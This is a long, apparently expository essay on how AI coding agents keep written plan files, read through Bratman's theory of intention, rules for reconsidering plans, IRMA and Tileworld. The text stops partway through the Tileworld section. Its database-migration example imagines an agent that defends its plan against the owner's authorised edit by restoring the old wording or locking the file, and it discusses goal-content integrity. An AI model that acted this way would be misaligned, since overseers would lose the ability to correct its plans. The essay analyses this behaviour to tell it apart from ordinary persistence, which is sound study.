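# Intention and Self-Binding as Models for the Stability of AI Agents' Written Plans

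## Written plans in AI agents and the question they raise

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, chooses one action after another to carry out a task. The most familiar examples are coding agents, which write and run software and can work on a single job for hours or days. The model can see only a limited amount of text at a time, so on a long job the agent keeps a written plan of steps, decisions and aims. It stores the plan outside the model, usually in an ordinary file, and rereads it while it works. The agent can change this file, as can its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) and any other program with access to the folder.

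Unlike a plan in a person's mind, an AI agent's written plan can be reworded by someone else, which raises the question of what keeps it stable. Two theories about human beings offer models. The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans that people do not readily reconsider. The social theorist Jon Elster studies self-binding, in which people change their circumstances now to make it harder to stray later. Whether either model fits an agent depends partly on how agents run.

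### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more. Training sets its weights, the numbers inside the model, and ordinary use does not change them, so the model by itself carries nothing over from one call to the next. In each call it has only what it learned in training and the text it receives. The context window limits the length of that text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, defines it as the most tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model can use in one call, counting both input and output. Bolin works at OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex.

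The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it text, runs its tool calls and stores its files. Engineers often call it a "harness"; Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, uses that word for the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's input. When a user types a request, the scaffold combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the end of the text and sends everything back. This loop repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. According to Bolin, one user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and Codex resends the conversation with each call to the model, so the text keeps growing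 towards the limit.

When the conversation gets close to the context window's limit, the scaffold shortens it, a step known as compaction. Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that the summary may lose detailed instructions from early on. Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted, so the user cannot read it. A new session in Claude Code keeps even less, since it starts in a fresh context window with none of the earlier conversation.

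A plan in a file survives both events if something brings it back into the window. Claude Code's scaffold does part of this automatically. According to Anthropic, after compaction it rereads up to five files that the agent has read or edited in the session, choosing the most recently changed. For a file of more than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the name and location, and the model must reopen the file to see its contents. So a short plan that the agent updates constantly will probably return automatically, but a long one left untouched for hours may not. The scaffold also adds a note to the conversation when a file that the model read earlier has changed on disk.

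How much an agent depends on the file varies with the model. An engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window. The engineer responded by clearing the window and starting a fresh agent from a handoff document. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the tendency largely went away, and the engineer dropped the resets and ran one continuous session with compaction.

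### Plan files in current use

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* provides a template for Codex and reports that a very similar file kept the agent working for more than seven hours from a single prompt. The agent writes the plan, and the user can check it before the long run begins. Once the work is under way, the agent has instructions to go on to the next milestone without asking and to settle ambiguities itself. It must keep the plan updated with a progress list, a record of surprises, a log of decisions with the reason for each, and a retrospective. It must also add a note at the bottom describing and explaining every revision. It must always be possible to restart the work from the plan alone, with no memory of what came before, which is roughly the position of an agent at the start of a new session.

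OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a longer run, of about 25 hours, in which the model GPT-5.3-Codex built a design tool of some 30,000 lines of code from an empty folder. The setup divided the written material among four files. The first held the specification, to keep the target fixed. The second held the milestones, a check for each, and decision notes meant "to avoid oscillation", that is, to stop the agent from going back and forth on the same decision. The third contained the agent's working instructions, and the fourth recorded status and decisions during the run. Codex returned to these files repeatedly, and OpenAI credits them with preventing drift. This claim rests on the judgement of the person who set up the run, since there was no comparison run without the files.

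Codex can now also keep the aim outside any file. Its goal mode, which left the experimental stage on 21 May 2026 according to the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026), stores an objective with the conversation, and the scaffold restarts the agent whenever it stops before meeting that objective. The goal's text is both the starting prompt and the test of completion, as OpenAI's *Prompting* explains, and the user can edit it at any time. The model can start a goal and mark one complete when the evidence supports that, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear one, according to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*. In effect, OpenAI has separated control of the aim from control of the steps.

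Claude Code's main safeguard comes before the work begins. In plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, and the scaffold blocks edits to the source code until the user approves. Anthropic notes one exception, for terminal sessions in which the user has enabled the option to bypass permissions. The user can send the plan back with comments or rewrite it in a text editor before the agent proceeds. An optional setting lets the user approve the plan and clear the planning conversation in one step, after which the agent no longer has the discussion that led to the plan.

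Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineering teams, recommends saving the approved plan in a file called plan.md. When the work departs from the plan, the commit that changes the code should also update plan.md, and the team can add a small script to enforce this. A log records the revisions and who accepted the plan.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, follows the same order. The agent asks questions, studies the code and writes the plan, then the user edits it and clicks a button to build. Cursor gives the model dedicated tools for creating and updating plans. When the result is wrong, though, Cursor's *Plan Mode* advises the user to undo the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again, since this is often faster than correcting an agent halfway through.

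In all three products, the agent drafts the plan and the user may rewrite it, so a plan that has been in use for a while is likely to have two authors. The companies differ over how much detail a plan should specify. The engineer at Anthropic told a planning agent to cover only the product and its broad design, fearing that a mistake in a technical detail would carry over into everything built on it. OpenAI's template calls for exact commands and function names. A plan like that gives a new session more to work from, but it also contains more details that could be wrong.

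### A database that has to move

Suppose that a small online shop wants its customer records in a new database, and gives the job to a coding agent. The work takes several sessions, each of which starts with an empty window and a reading of the plan file. The file looks like this:

**Aim:** Move every customer record to the new database and lose none.

1. List the tables in the old database and the programs that use them.
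2. Create matching tables in the new database.
3. Copy the existing records across in batches.
4. Set the old database to send each new change to the new one.
5. Switch the shop's programs to the new database one at a time.
6. Shut down the old database.

**Decisions:** Switch programs one at a time, so that a fault in one does not stop the others. (Session one.)

The agent finishes the first three steps in sessions one and two. In session three, it finds that step four is impossible because the company that hosts the old database does not allow that database to send changes anywhere. This also affects step five, which is safe only if both databases hold the same records while the programs move from one to the other. Suppose the agent logs the reason and replaces step four with a new step in which each program writes every change to both databases.

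Before session four, the user rewrites step five in the file to read "Switch all programs on Sunday night, with the shop offline for two hours." The user owns the shop and is entitled to do this. But the user does not update the log, so the agent begins session four with a plan whose fifth step contradicts a decision recorded, with its reason, a few lines below.

### Goals, plans and goal-content integrity

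An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. A plan, by contrast, is an arrangement of steps and decisions for reaching a goal, and an agent can discard the whole plan and keep the goal. In the example, the six steps are a plan. Having the two databases hold the same records is an instrumental goal, which is why the agent could give up one way of achieving it in session three and look for another.

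The aim line is harder to classify. For the shopkeeper, the move is a means, perhaps to a lower monthly bill. For the agent, it could be a terminal goal, one it would pursue whatever anyone later says. It could equally be a means to doing what the principal asks, in which case a new instruction would replace the old one and the agent's goal would be unaffected. The file's wording is the same either way, so reading it will not show whether the move is a means or a terminal goal.

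The difference matters because goal-content integrity is a claim about terminal goals in particular. The idea is that a rational agent will tend to protect its present terminal goals from change, since an agent whose goals change will do less for the ones it has now. The claim comes from Omohundro, who argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced goal-seeking systems would protect their utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) from modification, and from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named it in 2012.

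Critics dispute the argument for the claim, but the claim covers only terminal goals, and step five is not one. An agent that resisted the shopkeeper's edit on these grounds would need a further reason. For example, it might have come to treat the step as an end in itself, or it might hold the plan's stated aim as a terminal goal and judge that switching in one night is more likely to lose records.

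### Persistence and defence

One question is whether the agent treats the file's content as a commitment that it can revise for good reasons (as in Bratman's account of intention), a terminal goal, or advice that it weighs afresh at each reading. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini hold that the stored text of such agents functions as their beliefs, desires and plans. Nowaczyk's engineering account, *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), identifies an agent's intentions with its active plans and tool calls, but assigns adopting and revising them to the architecture around the model. On that view, the model only proposes a plan, and the scaffold makes it binding. The other question is what would make an agent defend its plan against a change that its principal is entitled to make.

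Persistence and defence are easy to confuse, because an agent that sticks to its plan can look like one that defends it. An agent persists when it keeps following the plan, and defends the plan when it acts to prevent or undo an authorised change. If the agent had spent session three retrying step four, that would have been foolish persistence, but not defence, because there was no change to resist. If the user had edited step five during a session and the agent had kept following the old wording still in its context window, it would have moved one program across on its own, against the user's wishes, but only because the new text had not reached the model. Claude Code's note about changed files guards against this kind of accident.

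The agent is also not defending its plan if it reads the new step, tells the user that a fault on Sunday night could stop every program at once, and then does as the user decides. It is defending the plan once it puts the old wording back or locks the file so that the user cannot edit it again. An agent might also defend a plan it does not stick to, abandoning its own steps at the slightest difficulty but restoring them whenever somebody else changes them.

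An agent can also undo a user's change by mistake. OpenAI's template requires the agent to carry each revision through every section of the plan so that the whole stays consistent. An agent following that rule opens the shop's file in session four, finds that step five contradicts the log, takes the step for a slip and corrects it to match. The user's change is lost, just as if the agent had meant to defeat it. The two cases differ in whether the agent had reason to believe that the change came from its principal, and a plain text file does not show who typed a given line. The template's decision log has a field for the author of each entry, and Anthropic's lesson calls for a record of who accepted the plan, so a team that keeps such records can at least find out afterwards whose wording the agent overwrote. The shopkeeper edited the step but not the log, so the agent had no sign that the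 change was the shopkeeper's.

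## What an intention does in Bratman's planning theory

When the agent in the shop example put step five back, it treated a logged decision as something the rest of the plan had to fit. People treat their own decisions in much the same way, and Michael Bratman's planning theory is an account of why they do so and how far it is reasonable. Bratman (1987) set out the theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which developed a series of papers from the early 1980s.

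The theory is about states of mind. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) distinguishes two uses of the word "plan". It can mean an abstract structure, something like a list of what to do in which circumstances, or the state of having a plan, which belongs in the same category as beliefs and desires. He uses it in the second sense. The shop's plan file is a text that describes a structure, and the same text could be in the folder of an agent with no intention of following it. Applying the theory to the example therefore assumes that the agent holds the plan its file describes.

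### The roles of an intention

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman begins with intentions about the future, which exist before there is any action to explain, and asks what they do in a person's life. Philosophers had usually started from intentional action. When someone raises an arm to call a cab, the intention can seem to be just the desire for a cab and the belief that this is how to get one, suitably connected to the movement. An intention to fly home on Sunday would then be a similar mixture of desire and belief.

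One function of an intention is to settle a question. Someone who intends to go to the library this afternoon normally regards the question of whether to go as closed, which a desire to go would not achieve. As Bratman observes, people sometimes settle on one of several equally attractive options, and the choice then guides what they do even though nothing in their desires or beliefs favoured it. Step five of the shop's plan, in its original wording, has the agent switch programs one at a time without specifying the order. Suppose the stock program and the newsletter program would be equally good to start with, and the agent picks the stock program. That closes the question, and the next test the agent writes will be for the stock program.

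An intention also controls conduct. If I plan to take a cab at six and see that it is now six, I normally at least try to take one, without needing to decide again. In the shop, when the agent finds that all the records have been copied and both databases are receiving changes, it simply starts on step five.

Intentions also lead to further reasoning. A traveller who has decided to fly home on Sunday has to work out how to get to the airport. Once the agent has decided to create matching tables, it has to work out what to do about, say, a column of dates in a format that the new database does not accept. The question arises only because of the earlier decision, and a proposed answer is relevant only if it would help to carry out that decision.

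Much of this later reasoning fills in plans that were deliberately or unavoidably incomplete. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, distinguishes two ways a plan can be partial. It can omit details, as when a cook plans to buy cheese without deciding how many grams, or timing, as when the cook hasn't decided whether the pasta or the oil goes into the trolley first. The shop's plan is partial in both ways, since it gives no size for the batches in step three and no order for the programs in step five. An agent in session one would have had little basis for choosing the size or the order.

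Plans are also hierarchical. The plan to reach an end contains smaller plans for the means, so part of a plan can change while the rest stays in place. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, gives the example of a student who keeps the plan of earning a law degree but switches from criminal law to tort law. The shop's agent did something similar when it replaced step four and kept the aim.

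### Three norms on plans

Bratman holds that these roles come with norms, and that someone who violates them is reasoning badly about what to do.

The first norm is consistency. Bratman calls a set of intentions weakly consistent if they could all fit into one plan that is possible to carry out, and strongly consistent if that plan could also succeed while the person's beliefs are true. Someone who knows there is time for only one can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but cannot rationally intend to do both. The shop's file fails even the weak test after the user's edit, because no one can switch the programs one at a time and also switch them all on Sunday night. An agent that reads the file has a conflict to resolve, but consistency does not determine which line to drop. In session three, the original step four failed the strong test, because nobody can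 rationally go on intending what they believe they cannot do.

The second norm is means-end coherence. A person must fill in a plan with at least the means and preliminary steps they believe it now needs to succeed. By session three, the agent needed some way of keeping the databases alike for step five to go ahead safely, but it did not yet need to know how to shut down the old database. The norm usually doesn't require a particular step. Elijah Millgram, in a review of Bratman's 2018 collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, notes that there is rarely exactly one way to get something done, so a person who dislikes one means can generally look for another without giving up the end.

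The third norm is stability, which makes it rational, by default, not to reconsider an intention once it is formed. People can still change their minds, and sometimes they should, but plans would be of little use if people constantly reconsidered them. Which changes in circumstances justify reconsidering a plan is a separate and harder question.

### Framework reasons

Consistency and coherence together explain how an earlier decision shapes a later one. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and has to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend then, so he cannot consider the limousine without reconsidering that plan. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them in the ordinary way, by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

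The planned meeting makes the limousine inadmissible before the options are compared, rather than counting as a drawback to be weighed against the comfort of the ride. Bratman describes this effect as a filter on options and calls the considerations that intentions supply in this way framework reasons. They determine which options are relevant and which are admissible, whereas ordinary reasons, based on what a person wants and believes, bear on which admissible option is best.

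The shop's agent had to make a choice of this kind when step four collapsed. Suppose it could think of three ways forward:

- have each program write every change to both databases;
- run a job that copies new changes across every few minutes;
- switch all the programs at once, so that the databases never need to match while both are in use.

The logged decision to switch programs one at a time excludes the third option, so the agent compares only the other two. It might note that writing to both databases means changing more code, and that a copying job would leave the new database a few minutes behind. If the logged decision were an ordinary reason, the third option would still be in the comparison, with an added reason against it. The agent would also risk counting the same reason twice. The reason recorded in the log is that a fault in one program should not stop the others, and the agent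 already weighed this in session one. Adding a penalty for departing from the decision would give that concern more weight than it had then.

The filter is less strict than this suggests. Cariani points out that people often think about options outside their present plans when they plan conditionally, preparing a bicycle route for a dry weekend and a museum trip for a wet one. Similarly, the shop's agent could stick with the one-by-one method while working out how to switch everything at once if that fails. The filter is also only a default, and Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) included a mechanism for overriding it in the design for artificial agents that they based on the theory.

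### Why people need intentions about the future

According to Bratman, framework reasons get their force from what the whole practice of planning contributes to satisfying a person's rational desires, and have no independent authority. He therefore has to explain why anyone should make plans when they could decide at the moment of action.

Part of his answer is that deliberation takes time and other limited resources. Someone who left every question until the last moment would answer most of them badly. Planning lets a person think when there is time and act on the result later. Bratman and colleagues add in their 1988 paper that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. An agent that rechecked every program's dependencies at the start of each session might still be studying the shop while customers were placing new orders.

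Intentions also help people coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. Bratman's wife can plan to meet him at the airport because he has settled on a flight. Others are more willing to make lunch appointments with a person who is known to keep them. An author who is confident of not dropping a book at the first excuse can justify the sacrifices of the early chapters. In the shop, session three can build on session one's decisions only if they still stand, and the owner may have asked a colleague to be on hand when the first program moves. Each change to such a plan therefore burdens somebody, and a designer could attach an explicit penalty to it.

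These two rationales don't always apply together. A very fast agent might have little need to save on deliberation but still have strong reason to be predictable, because the people who rely on its plan still think at human speed.

### Why an intention is not a terminal goal

Bratman distinguishes intentions from ends, which are roughly terminal goals, even though intentions involve commitment. Many intentions are entirely instrumental, such as an intention to renew a passport. People also often have ends that they know they cannot achieve together, which the consistency requirement forbids for intentions.

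In a 1984 paper, Bratman describes a player with a video game under each hand who is trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked, so that both shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Each shot is difficult and there is a reward for hitting either target, so it is sensible to try for both. Bratman argues that intending to hit both would be irrational, because those intentions would be inconsistent with what the player believes. Since the player is not being irrational, he concludes that it must be possible to aim at something, and even to do it intentionally, without strictly intending to do it.

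The most important difference for written plans is what happens when the reasons change. Because an intention rests on reasons, Donald Davidson concluded that it is like an interim report, a judgement of what is desirable given present information, with no claim on a person whose view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this makes intentions too flimsy, because people do not, and should not, reconsider the underlying reasons whenever they learn something new. But he also writes that "Reasonable stability is not stubbornness". An intention can outlast small shifts in its support, but the person has no independent reason to keep it once they see that its support has gone.

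Suppose the shop's agent discovers that all the programs reach the database through one shared piece of code, so a fault there would stop them all. The decision to switch the programs one at a time was meant to contain faults, and it no longer does, so the agent should drop it but keep the aim of moving the records. If the shopkeeper then calls off the move because the old host has cut its price, and the agent was moving the records because the shopkeeper wanted them moved, it should drop that aim too. An agent with the move as a terminal goal would want to carry on.

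People can intend things they value for their own sake, as when someone visits an old friend out of friendship. But the intention to go on Tuesday depends on whether Tuesday suits the friend. So the argument for goal-content integrity gives an agent a reason to protect a plan only while the plan serves its ends.

### The bootstrapping objection

Bratman denied that intending to do something is itself a reason to do it, because that would allow what he called bootstrapping. In the standard case, from his 1987 book, a person firmly judges one end better than another but, out of weakness, decides on the worse one. If the decision added a reason, it could tip the balance in favour of taking steps towards the worse end, even though the person still thinks the decision was a bad one. John Broome has a gentler example. Someone makes a mistake in weighing up a trip to Paris and decides to go, then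 notices the mistake before spending anything. They should change their mind, but if intentions were reasons and the balance was close enough, the mistaken decision would justify going.

Framework reasons avoid this result because they don't change the weight of the reasons for or against an option. If the traveller reconsiders whether to go to Paris, the earlier intention gives no additional reason to go.

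But the objection proves less than its reputation suggests. Its examples are all decisions made out of weakness or by mistake, so they do not show that a well-made decision adds no weight. A defender of intentions as reasons can also say that discovering the mistake is a new reason, strong enough to outweigh whatever the intention contributed. Appealing to framework reasons does not make bad decisions harmless either, because a bad decision keeps better options out of consideration until someone reopens it.

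Bratman's side of the dispute is safer for an agent rereading a file. The line "Switch programs one at a time" reads the same whether a careful or a careless session wrote it. If the agent gave the line weight merely because it was there, it would also give weight to its own past mistakes. The recorded reason is a better guide, which is a good argument for requiring one in plan files.

### Reducing intentions to beliefs and desires

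Some philosophers, including David Velleman and Michael Ridge, accept that people plan but hold that an intention is some combination of desires and beliefs, not a distinct kind of state. Bratman's case against them is mostly indirect. He argues that treating intentions as distinct better explains how they coordinate activities and why they, unlike desires, are subject to a norm of consistency. This does not refute the opposing view, since a sufficiently elaborate combination of desires and beliefs might play the same role.

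A related proposal reduces only the norms on intention to norms on belief. Gilbert Harman observed that people who intend to do something generally think they will do it. Suppose I intend an end, believe that it requires a certain step, and do not intend to take that step. I then seem to believe that I will reach the end, that reaching it requires the step, and that I will not take the step. Those beliefs are inconsistent, and perhaps means-end incoherence is nothing more than that inconsistency. Millgram reports Bratman's reply, which is that people can be wrong about their own intentions. After its conversation has been shortened, the shop's agent might believe that its plan includes a final comparison of the two databases when it does not. Its beliefs would be consistent, but its plan would still be incoherent, because its goal of losing no records requires a check that it has not planned.

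Cariani thinks it hardly matters for artificial agents whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires. Even if they do, a designer who wants some of an agent's states to filter options and others only to be weighed has enough reason to treat the two kinds separately.

### Whether the norms add anything, and the answer from self-governance

A more radical objection is that the norms themselves are an illusion. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny argue that what a person should do depends on the reasons for and against each option, and that there is no further requirement to keep one's intentions in order. If the means are worth taking, the reasons already favour them, and if the end was foolish, having adopted it does not make the means any better. Kolodny has described the concern with coherence for its own sake as a concern with "psychic tidiness". Bratman raises the same challenge to his own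 view in his 2016 lectures, *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*. People commonly want things they cannot have together, and want an end without wanting the means, and no one calls them irrational, so he asks why plans should be different.

Saving time and helping coordination are reasons to be the sort of person who plans, but they do not show that someone should comply with the norms on a particular occasion when breaking them would do better. Bratman came to think that this pragmatic argument needed a supplement, which he developed in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009) and later work. In the 2009 paper, he argues that a person normally has a reason to conform to the norms in the particular case, and that this reason comes from self-governance.

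The idea is that governing one's own actions means acting from one's own standpoint on the matter at hand, which requires a reasonably clear standpoint. Someone who intends an end but refuses every means to it, or who intends two things that cannot both happen, has no clear standpoint. Governing one's own life therefore requires consistency and coherence, and a person who cares about doing so has a reason to meet these requirements each time.

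Stability needs a further argument, because a person could have clear intentions at every moment and still keep changing them. Bratman uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The values behind the two options are so different that neither outweighs the other. Suppose he decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each choice expresses something he values, so he governs himself at each moment, but he does not govern himself over time because the connection between his earlier and later intentions has broken.

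Bratman compares this connection with acting together with other people. In a joint project, each participant intends that the others' intentions play their part, and each tries to make their detailed plans fit with everyone else's. One person's actions at different times can have a similar structure, except that influence runs only forwards. A closer comparison is a cathedral built over several generations, where the first masons affect the last but not the reverse. A coding agent's sessions are similar. In session four, the agent can try to make its steps fit the decisions it left in session one, but it cannot send a question back to that session.

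If the person cares about governing their life over time, that concern can favour keeping to a plan when other considerations do not settle the matter, and sometimes even when temptation has shifted their judgement. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) calls the result a "modest plan conservatism". It is modest because the person's other ends can outweigh the concern, and because the concern does not support keeping a plan they have conclusive reason to change.

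Millgram doubts that the concern with self-governance is common or strong enough to explain why we should plan coherently. People have children, take jobs that leave them at an employer's mercy and enjoy stories about being swept away by passion, none of which suggests a great desire to be in charge of their own plans. He also raises an objection that applies directly to agents that work for someone else. A battalion commander acting under orders is supposed to plan coherently, and if he doesn't, he makes the same mistake as a self-governing person who fails to. The explanation ought to be the same in both cases, but self-governance can hardly explain the commander's mistake.

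The shop's agent resembles the commander in that its principal needs a consistent plan that includes the necessary steps, whether or not the agent has any interest in governing itself. So Bratman's earlier grounds for the norms, limited time and coordination, transfer to the agent more easily than his later one, self-governance. But this leaves open why the agent should keep to its plan in the cases that prompted the later argument, where departing from the plan this once looks better.

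### Inertia, stability and plasticity

Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that inertia and stability are different, though Bratman's 1987 book uses the terms interchangeably. Inertia is a passive psychological tendency of an intention to persist until the time for action unless something disturbs it. Stability, in Bratman's considered sense, is an assessment of whether someone is reasonable in keeping an intention or reopening it, so a person who reconsiders at the right moment can be stable without being inert. Makowski thinks that Bratman's account still leans towards inertia, because its main supports all favour carrying on: the time and effort that reconsidering takes, people's habits of not reconsidering, and what Bratman calls the snowball effect, in which acting on an intention changes the world so that continuing makes more sense.

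For simplicity, Bratman also assumes that people abandon an intention only by reconsidering it in some way, though he concedes in a note that in an earthquake he might just drop his plan to play bridge. Makowski replies that smaller disruptions of this kind are common, especially in business, politics and travel, and that a theory of planning should cover them. He therefore proposes a further norm, plasticity, adapted from the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbiński. A plastic planner is ready to modify a plan in response to news about its environment, deliberately leaves some of the means open, and has alternatives in mind. Makowski's example of failure is a businessman who prepares his company for a merger, considers nothing else, and takes heavy losses when the other firm withdraws.

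Not every example supports a new norm. One of Makowski's travellers plans to see Asia, starting with Japan, and goes to Singapore instead after a tsunami. This looks like a change to a lower part of the plan that leaves the upper part in place, which Bratman's hierarchy already allows, and the traveller presumably thought about the change. The point about alternatives prepared in advance is stronger. If step four of the shop's plan had read "Set the old database to send each change to the new one; if the host forbids this, have each program write to both", the agent could have changed course in session three without reconsidering any of the plan.

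The distinction between inertia and stability also applies to the plan file. The file has inertia almost by definition, since its words stay the same until someone edits them, but that does not make the plan stable. An agent could reread the same lines at the start of every session and reconsider every decision from scratch, leaving the plan no more settled than if nobody had written it down.

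## When an agent should reopen its plan

Under Bratman's norm of stability, a planner keeps its plan by default, but the norm does not specify which changes should make the planner reconsider. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several rules for when to reconsider, and researchers have tested some of them on simulated agents.

### Reconsideration and revision

Cariani treats reopening a plan and changing it as separate problems. Reconsideration undoes a commitment and reopens the question it had settled. Revision follows only if the planner then chooses differently and has to make the rest of the plan fit. Suppose you have train tickets and a hotel room for a weekend in New York to see a musical, and then a favourite artist announces a show in Washington. You may well reconsider. If you still prefer the musical, you have nothing to revise, but if you now prefer the concert,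 you have to cancel the hotel and sell your ticket for the musical.

You might reconsider because a new option comes up, because you learn that the theatre has postponed the musical, or because you find that you no longer enjoy musicals.

When the plan is in a file, one party can reconsider it and another can revise it. Before session four, the shopkeeper reconsidered the plan but did only about half of the revising, writing a new step five and leaving the logged decision unchanged. The agent has to finish the revision without knowing the reasoning that led to it.

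### Habits of reconsideration

People usually don't decide whether to reconsider a plan. Someone on the way to the library passes a cinema and keeps walking without considering the film. Bratman's account of stability centres on cases like this. Since the walker did no reasoning to assess, Bratman assesses the habit by its consequences. Ignoring cinemas on the way to the library saves time and attention, though it occasionally makes the person miss a good film. If the habit is reasonable for this person to have, then walking on is rational each time the habit produces it, even when the film is excellent. By the same standard, someone who habitually ignores fire alarms is irrational to ignore one even when it is false.

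This is a form of two-tier consequentialism, in which consequences justify the habit and the habit justifies the particular decision. Rule utilitarianism has the same structure, since it judges acts by rules and rules by the good they do. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this "rule-worship", because if a rule's only merit is that following it does good, there is no reason to follow it when you know that breaking it would do more. The same objection can be made against habits of reconsideration. Suppose the walker does stop to think, and sees that the library will be just as useful tomorrow, while the film is showing for the last time tonight. Going to the library anyway, because sticking to plans is generally good, looks like worship of a habit.

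Bratman answers Smart's objection by restricting the two-tier argument to cases in which the person does not deliberate. Once the walker has thought about it and found the film better, the usefulness of the habit no longer makes the library the rational choice. The argument therefore doesn't help someone who has reconsidered a plan and been drawn away from it.

An unrestricted version, which Bratman finds suggested in the philosopher Edward McClennen's work, would extend the same justification to people who have reflected. Bratman thinks the restricted version is right for reflective planners like us, but conjectures that the unrestricted one may be better for designing an artificial planner with limited resources. That was plausible for the programs of 1992, because a designer could choose whichever rules gave the best results over many runs, and the program had no view of its own about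 whether a rule made sense on a given occasion.

An agent built on a language model often reasons in words before it acts, and it may conclude that leaving the plan would be better this time. A designer who still wants it to keep to the plan would have to argue that the habit of doing so is more reliable than the agent's judgement on the spot. That may often be true, but it needs evidence about the particular agent. In his 2016 lectures, Bratman lists a two-tier account among several possible defences of the planning norms and develops a different one.

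### The 1988 architecture

Four years before that conjecture, *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, by Bratman, Israel and Pollack, described a machine design that included such habits. Later writers call it IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a library of recipes for achieving various effects.

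1. A means-end reasoner looks for gaps in the adopted plans and proposes ways to fill them. An opportunity analyser proposes further options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings, whether a chance to gain something or a threat to avoid.
2. A compatibility filter compares each option with the adopted plans and screens out those that conflict.
3. A deliberation process weighs the surviving options against one another in the light of the agent's beliefs and desires. Its choice becomes a new intention and joins the plans.

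The filter override specifies the conditions under which an agent should consider an option that the compatibility filter would otherwise exclude. When an incompatible option meets one of those conditions, the agent weighs it against the intended act it conflicts with. The agent may still keep its earlier intention, so an override can lead it to reconsider its plan without changing it.

The compatibility filter can be rough. It might check only whether two actions overlap in time and place, which a computer can do quickly. A "leaky" filter lets some incompatible options through and a "clogged" one blocks some compatible ones, but either kind can still save more work than it takes to run.

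To show what a good override has to do, Bratman and colleagues imagine Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a terminal with a faulty display, assumes the picture tube has burned out, and brings a new one. They then vary what Rosie finds on arrival.

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reopen the plan? | What deliberation leads to, or would have led to | Was that worthwhile? |
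|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes | Turning it up, which is far cheaper | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair, which is slightly better | No, the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Replacement, as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| A spare tube of another kind, worse than the new one | No | Keeping to the plan | Yes |
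| A spare tube, slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | No | Using the spare | No, Rosie missed a cheap improvement |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing the two would crowd out important work | No | Using the spare | Yes |

Bratman and colleagues call the robot cautious when it reopens a plan in response to an incompatible option, and bold when it does not. In the last case, Rosie installs the inferior tube but does nothing wrong, because the time spent choosing the better tube would have outweighed its benefit. This would look like a mistake to someone who judged an agent only by whether it ended up with the best available option.

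No override can get every case right. If picture tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reopen the plan whenever an alternative to replacement turns up, even though some old tubes will turn out to be worn out. If the tubes differ very little, it should usually ignore the spare. A more selective override reduces wasted thinking but makes the agent miss more opportunities. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, raising the thresholds when it notices fruitless deliberation and lowering them when it notices lost opportunities.

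The override is useful only if it takes less effort than deliberation. Otherwise, as Cariani points out, the agent could deliberate about all its options all the time. The override must therefore predict the outcome of deliberation imperfectly. If it readmitted exactly the options that the agent would choose, there would be nothing left to deliberate about, and the agent could adopt each readmitted option immediately. For some tasks, deliberation is so simple that an agent doesn't need a filter. Cariani doubts that these include most of the planning we would want from a capable agent. He mentions deciding when to change the subject of a conversation and completing a half-written script, where computing power alone will not settle what to do next.

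### Tests in Tileworld

The 1988 paper left the contents of the override open. Two years later, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette specified them for Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent moves around pushing tiles into holes. Each hole has a point value, obstacles block the way, and holes appear and disappear while the agent works. Pollack and Ringuette meant Tileworld as an abstract version of an office where a robot carries messages.

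Their agent picks a hole to fill and treats filling it as an intention. When a new hole appears, the agent reopens that choice only if

points for the alternative − points for the current goal > *v*

where *v* is a number set by the experimenter. Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 5 points when one worth 8 appears. The difference is 3. With *v* at 2, the agent reopens its choice. With *v* at 4, it carries on and gives the new hole no further thought.

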